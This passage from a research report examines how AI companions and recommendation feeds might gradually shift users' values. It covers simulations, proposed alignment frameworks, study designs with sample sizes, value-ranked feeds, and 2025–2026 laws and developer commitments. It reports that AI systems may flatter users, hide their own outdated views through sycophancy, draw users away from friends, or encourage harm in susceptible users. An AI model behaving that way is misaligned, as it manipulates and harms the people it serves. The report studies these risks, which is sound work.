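The full model adds the influence of neighbours and some random variation. In the simplest version, with one person and surroundings that change at a steady speed, the person ends up (α + λ) ÷ (λ*w*) steps behind. The paper's default settings are 0.05 for *w* and 0.1 for both α and λ. The formula gives these lags:

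| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Person's lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in this version, a stronger pull always lowers welfare. An assistant that updates its picture faster does less harm, as the last row shows. They call α "alignment strength", a confusing name because α measures how hard the assistant pulls on its user, not how well it serves them.

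People in the model don't notice the problem because they keep using the assistant as long as it resembles them. The gap between person and assistant is 1 ÷ λ, or ten steps at the default setting, regardless of how strong the pull is. Person and assistant can therefore agree with each other while both fall far behind the world, which is the model's "trust trap". In one simulation, the surroundings changed suddenly. A group with a weak pull (0.1) recovered quickly, while a group with a strong pull (0.5) remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape because it hides how outdated the assistant's picture is.

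The result depends heavily on the model's definition of welfare as how well people's values fit their surroundings, which assumes that the surroundings are moving in the right direction. The researchers acknowledge this and note that an anchor to older values could protect people if, for example, society were abandoning human rights. Suppose everyone around Dana were giving up friends for companions. In the model, an assistant that kept her attached to her friends would lower her welfare. The model also treats values as points that move smoothly, gives everyone an assistant with the same settings, and uses no data from real people. It shows how an assistant that learns only from the past could slow changes in people's values, but it doesn't show when that would be bad.

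### Judging how the change happened

Two recent proposals are attempts to judge how a person's values change without first deciding which values the person should end up with. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment*, presented at a workshop in January 2026 and posted in July, would let a system improve a person's wellbeing only within five constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, although they are limits on the system rather than wishes a user has expressed.

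| Constraint | What it requires of the system | How it applies to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Avoid lasting conflict between her urges, goals, identity and values | Broken if she still sees herself as a loyal friend but keeps cancelling |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave her with few regrets when she looks back | Met, because she is content |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences close to what they would be under a chosen baseline | Depends on the baseline and the limit |
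| Epistemic integrity | Avoid adding to factual errors that affect what she wants | Broken if it persuaded her that her friends disliked her when they didn't |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open while it is unclear what she wants | Broken if it helped to leave her with no friends to go back to |

Reflective endorsement still relies on the person's preferences at the end, so sour grapes would pass this test. Bounded influence still needs a baseline. Kanwal and Tran want it to limit both the total amount of change and its speed, but their formula for speed instead caps the distance from the baseline at any one time. They don't specify how large any limit should be. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention suits cases of manipulation, but not cases where existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination and the person may need active help.

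Epistemic integrity looks like the most useful of the five for companions. People can agree that a chatbot should not lie about Dana's friends even if they disagree about how much she should see them. It wouldn't cover every case, since a companion could draw her away from people without telling her anything false.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) looks for the answer in people's reasons for holding their values. A list of preferences can show that someone puts career before relationships, but not whether this comes from ambition or social pressure. The paper therefore proposes "thick models of value", which record what a person's values are about, how they support one another and why the person holds them. In one version, a value is something that people pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice and that is not merely a means to something else.

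This gives a way to tell growth from drift. A new value can be an improvement, from the person's own point of view, if it corrects an error or omission in an old one or explains how to balance two that conflict. Dana would be describing a correction if she said that she used to accept every invitation for fear of being left out, and has since learned which friendships she enjoys. But if she can say only that the companion replies faster than people do, she has described a convenience, and it's doubtful that her idea of friendship has improved.

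One part of the proposal already exists as a method called moral graph elicitation. It uses a language model to interview people about what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants then judge which values are wiser in that situation. Some who began by quoting the Bible came to emphasise the girl's chance to consult mentors she trusted. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair. This is encouraging evidence that people accept the method, but it doesn't show that the method can detect manipulation.

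Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and they say it is an open question how to distinguish genuine moral help from subtle manipulation. A chatbot can also supply good reasons. After a year of evening conversations with her AI companion, Dana could explain thoughtfully why she needs fewer friends, and an interviewer would have to find out whether she or the companion first came up with that explanation.

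## How could a company or regulator detect and limit such change?

Someone has to show that a product changed its users' values before anyone can judge whether it was wrong for the product to do so. No experiment described so far has shown this for a product in everyday use, but a company with many new users could run one that would.

### A study that could find a lasting change

Suppose a company is about to launch an AI companion app. Researchers recruit several thousand adults who have never used an AI companion and give them the PVQ-RR, a 57-item questionnaire about values. They then give the app to a randomly chosen half. The other half agree to avoid AI companions, and both groups receive the same pay. Everyone answers the questionnaire again after three, six and twelve months. The first group then stops using the app, and everyone answers once more three months later.

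The comparison group shows how much people's values change over a year for reasons other than the app, such as a recession or election. The last survey shows whether a change lasts without the app's daily reminders. Questionnaires alone would leave some doubt, so the researchers should also record choices unrelated to the app, such as whether people give part of a bonus to charity, and ask a friend or relative of each participant what has changed.

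The first survey could affect the result. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often work out their preferences while they answer, so asking about preferences can change them. Someone who has just rated 57 portraits may be more alert to her values when she starts using the app. To test for this, the researchers could give only the later surveys to a randomly chosen part of each group.

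When most people already use a product, researchers can pay some of them to stop and compare them with the rest, but this method can miss lasting changes. Suppose an app permanently raises the priority people give to achievement by 0.2 SD in their first three months. If half of the users later stop, both halves will still be 0.2 SD above where they began. The experiment would correctly show that stopping changes nothing, but it would miss the whole effect of starting. This may have happened when researchers switched off X's algorithm. A company can avoid the problem by withholding a new feature, such as a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, from a random share of new customers.

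Experiments on individuals can also miss changes in how a whole population behaves. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) fits a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then simulates moving everyone to a chronological feed. In the simulation, users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. A survey of individuals' attitudes would show neither change. The model covers only retweets, so it can't show whether anyone's opinions or values would change.

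In a field experiment, researchers could assign whole schools or towns to each group, so that most friends are in the same one. This takes more people than assigning them individually, because pupils at the same school resemble each other. If each school has 100 pupils and 2% of the variation in answers is between schools, the study would need about three times as many pupils (1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98).

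### How many people it takes

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. A study comparing two equal groups then needs about 15.7 ÷ *d*² people in each group, where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false result and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

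| Effect | Earlier result of this size | People per group | With adjustment for earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | One open conversation about basic income | 120 | 60 |
| 0.12 SD | Switching on X's algorithm | 1,090 | 560 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of covert argument | 13,600 | 6,900 |

The earlier results concern political attitudes, so they are only a rough guide to how much values might change. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.7 between people's answers before and after, which multiplies the numbers by 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. A correlation of 0.9 would multiply them by 0.19. This method suits values well because adults' answers about them normally change slowly.

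If half of the people who get the app never open it, an effect of 0.12 SD on users becomes an intention-to-treat effect of 0.06 SD, and each group needs about 4,360 people instead of 1,090. Researchers who test all nineteen values separately should expect about one false alarm (19 × 0.05 = 0.95), so they should name in advance the values they expect to change.

A company with a billion users could easily run even the largest of these studies. A university would struggle to recruit 27,000 people for a year, so outside researchers will probably need a company's cooperation or a regulator's help to find small effects.

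### Small averages among a billion users

A shift of 0.034 standard deviations would be too small to notice in one person. But suppose the priority that a billion users give to caring fell by that much, and that people stop volunteering when this priority drops below a certain level. If scores follow a bell curve and 5% of users started below that level, the share would rise to about 5.36%, and 3.6 million more people would stop volunteering.

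Large changes in a small share of users could produce the same average. If 3.4% of users shifted by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't shift, the average would still be 0.034 SD, but 34 million people would have changed considerably. The simulated chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour only in its susceptible users could produce this pattern.

A study of users in general would need 13,600 people per group to detect that average. If researchers could recruit only from the 3.4%, 16 per group would be enough. They can't identify those people exactly, but they can recruit more people who seem likely to be affected, such as those who are lonely or recently bereaved. They should choose these groups before the study begins, because picking out the heaviest users afterwards would bring back the problem that people decide for themselves how much to use a product.

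### Feeds ranked by users' own values

A company could also try to limit unwanted influence by letting people choose which values their feed promotes. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate X posts from 0 to 6 on how strongly they expressed each of Schwartz's nineteen values. Users give each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the feed ranks posts by the weighted total. Suppose Dana sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and the other values to 0. A post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for achievement gets 5 − 1 = 4, while a post that scores 0 for caring and 6 for achievement gets −3 and ranks lower.

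In the first experiment, 141 people compared X's ranking of their own feed with a ranking by one of their most important values. They picked out the value-based feed 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed several.

X's ranking gave more prominence to personal values than to social ones, and the most to pleasure and excitement. The researchers didn't compare it with a chronological feed, so this may partly reflect what people post. When people could set the weights for all nineteen values, their feeds boosted posts about other people's welfare much more than posts about success and power. The order of these feeds had almost no relation to X's (a correlation of 0.06).

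The experiments show that people can steer a feed by their values, at least roughly. They don't show whether people would enjoy such a feed, how long they would spend on it or whether it would protect their values. If Dana set her weights after a year of watching reselling videos, the feed would promote whatever she had come to care about. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also warn that a platform or government could use the method to impose values on people.

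### Feeds that ask people to reflect

People may not know what they want from a feed until they see it. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks people what they want while they scroll. If too few videos match their answers, the extension simulates watching and liking suitable ones in a background tab so YouTube recommends more of them. It can also insert and remove videos directly.

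For ten days, eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version in which they had to open a settings page and restart the adjustment themselves. Videos of the kind people had asked for made up 49% of the feed with Compass and 20% with the simpler version. Compass users revised their stated wishes an average of 11.5 times each, while the other seven made one revision in total. One of the seven forgot that the extension existed, which suggests that a settings page would protect few people.

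With 15 participants, these results are only suggestive. Revising a wish could also broaden it, so more videos would match it. Most wishes were about topics, such as football or the Beatles, and few about broader habits such as compulsive use. Reminding someone that she wanted more history videos is different from protecting her concern for others.

### The cost in use

Neither feed study measured how much engagement a company would lose. The value-ranked feeds showed only 20 posts at a time, and Compass users watched in sessions of a set length. In the Italian simulation, the chronological feed modestly reduced engagement. Pisani and colleagues also designed a change that increased engagement while making audiences less separate, but its social benefits were only about a tenth as large as those of the chronological feed. The penalty on induced preference shifts reduced the simulated long-horizon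 recommender's engagement by about 30%.

The experiments on companions and advice suggest that making chatbots less warm or flattering would reduce engagement somewhat. But the companion experiment prescribed regular sessions and the advice experiments recorded only people's intentions, so the effect in everyday use is still uncertain. A company could measure it with an ordinary A/B test and ask both groups about their values some months later.

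### The law in late 2026

Lawmakers have mostly targeted deception and harm to children. The table shows which laws could also limit a gradual change that involves no deception.

| Law | What it mainly restricts | Could it limit gradual change without deception? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Probably not |
| California, 2025 | Companions that people could mistake for humans | No |
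| California, 2026 | Children's time with chatbots; "addictive" feeds for under-16s | Partly, for children |
| New York, 2025 | Companions without regular notices that they are not human | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Flattery and claimed relationships, for under-18s and users of unchecked age | Yes, for those users |
| Illinois, 2025 | Therapy by AI | Yes, but only in therapy |

*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities must assess each case separately, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part I*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the harm must be significant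 but can be psychological, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's ban on manipulative AI applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. A feed that learned a manipulative technique from data might therefore break the law, but a companion chatbot that only replied warmly every evening probably would not, even if its user gradually came to care less about friends.

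Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to offer at least one way of ranking content that does not use profiling, as Pisani and colleagues note. This requirement applies whether or not a platform deceives its users, but it protects only those who choose the ranking without profiling.

California's 2025 law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* also requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, on how they respond to suicidal users.

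In September 2026 California limited how long children can talk to chatbots and required companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Another new law requires social media companies to either drop features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for under-16s or keep under-16s off the platform. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has objected that the definition of "addictive" is broad enough to amount to a full ban for under-16s (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Both laws could reduce gradual influence by reducing exposure, whatever the chatbot or feed contains.

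New York's 2025 law defines AI companions narrowly, as systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2025). It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for research or efficiency, so it may not cover a general chatbot that someone starts to confide in. Operators must remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, though many companion users already know this (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025).

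The state's newer law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), goes much further. It covers most general chatbots as well as companions, though not systems that businesses use internally. Chatbots may not flatter users under 18, appeal to their emotions, claim to have feelings or a relationship with them, encourage them to isolate themselves, or use personal information from earlier sessions. Penalties reach $25,000 per violation. Adults get the same protection only until the operator has checked their age, so Dana would lose it once she proved that she is over 18.

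These bans apply to design features that could plausibly change what a child wants from other people, and most don't require proof of harm or deception. They may be difficult to enforce. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For instance, it is unclear whether praising a child's essay would count as flattery.

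Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for administrative tasks and records, but not to communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions. Fines reach $10,000 per violation. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so it is unclear how it applies to a general chatbot that comforts people without calling this therapy. It blocks good AI therapy as well as bad, including any that would help people live by their own values.

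### Developers' written commitments

AI companies have made broader promises about adults. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency. It directs its models to serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to support independent thinking and avoid encouraging reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection.

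Both commitments could apply to gradual influence that involves no deception, but neither settles whether a chatbot should serve the values Dana started with or those she has after a year of conversations. A company could test its promise by measuring new users' values before their first conversation and letting outside researchers publish whether and how those values changed over the following year.
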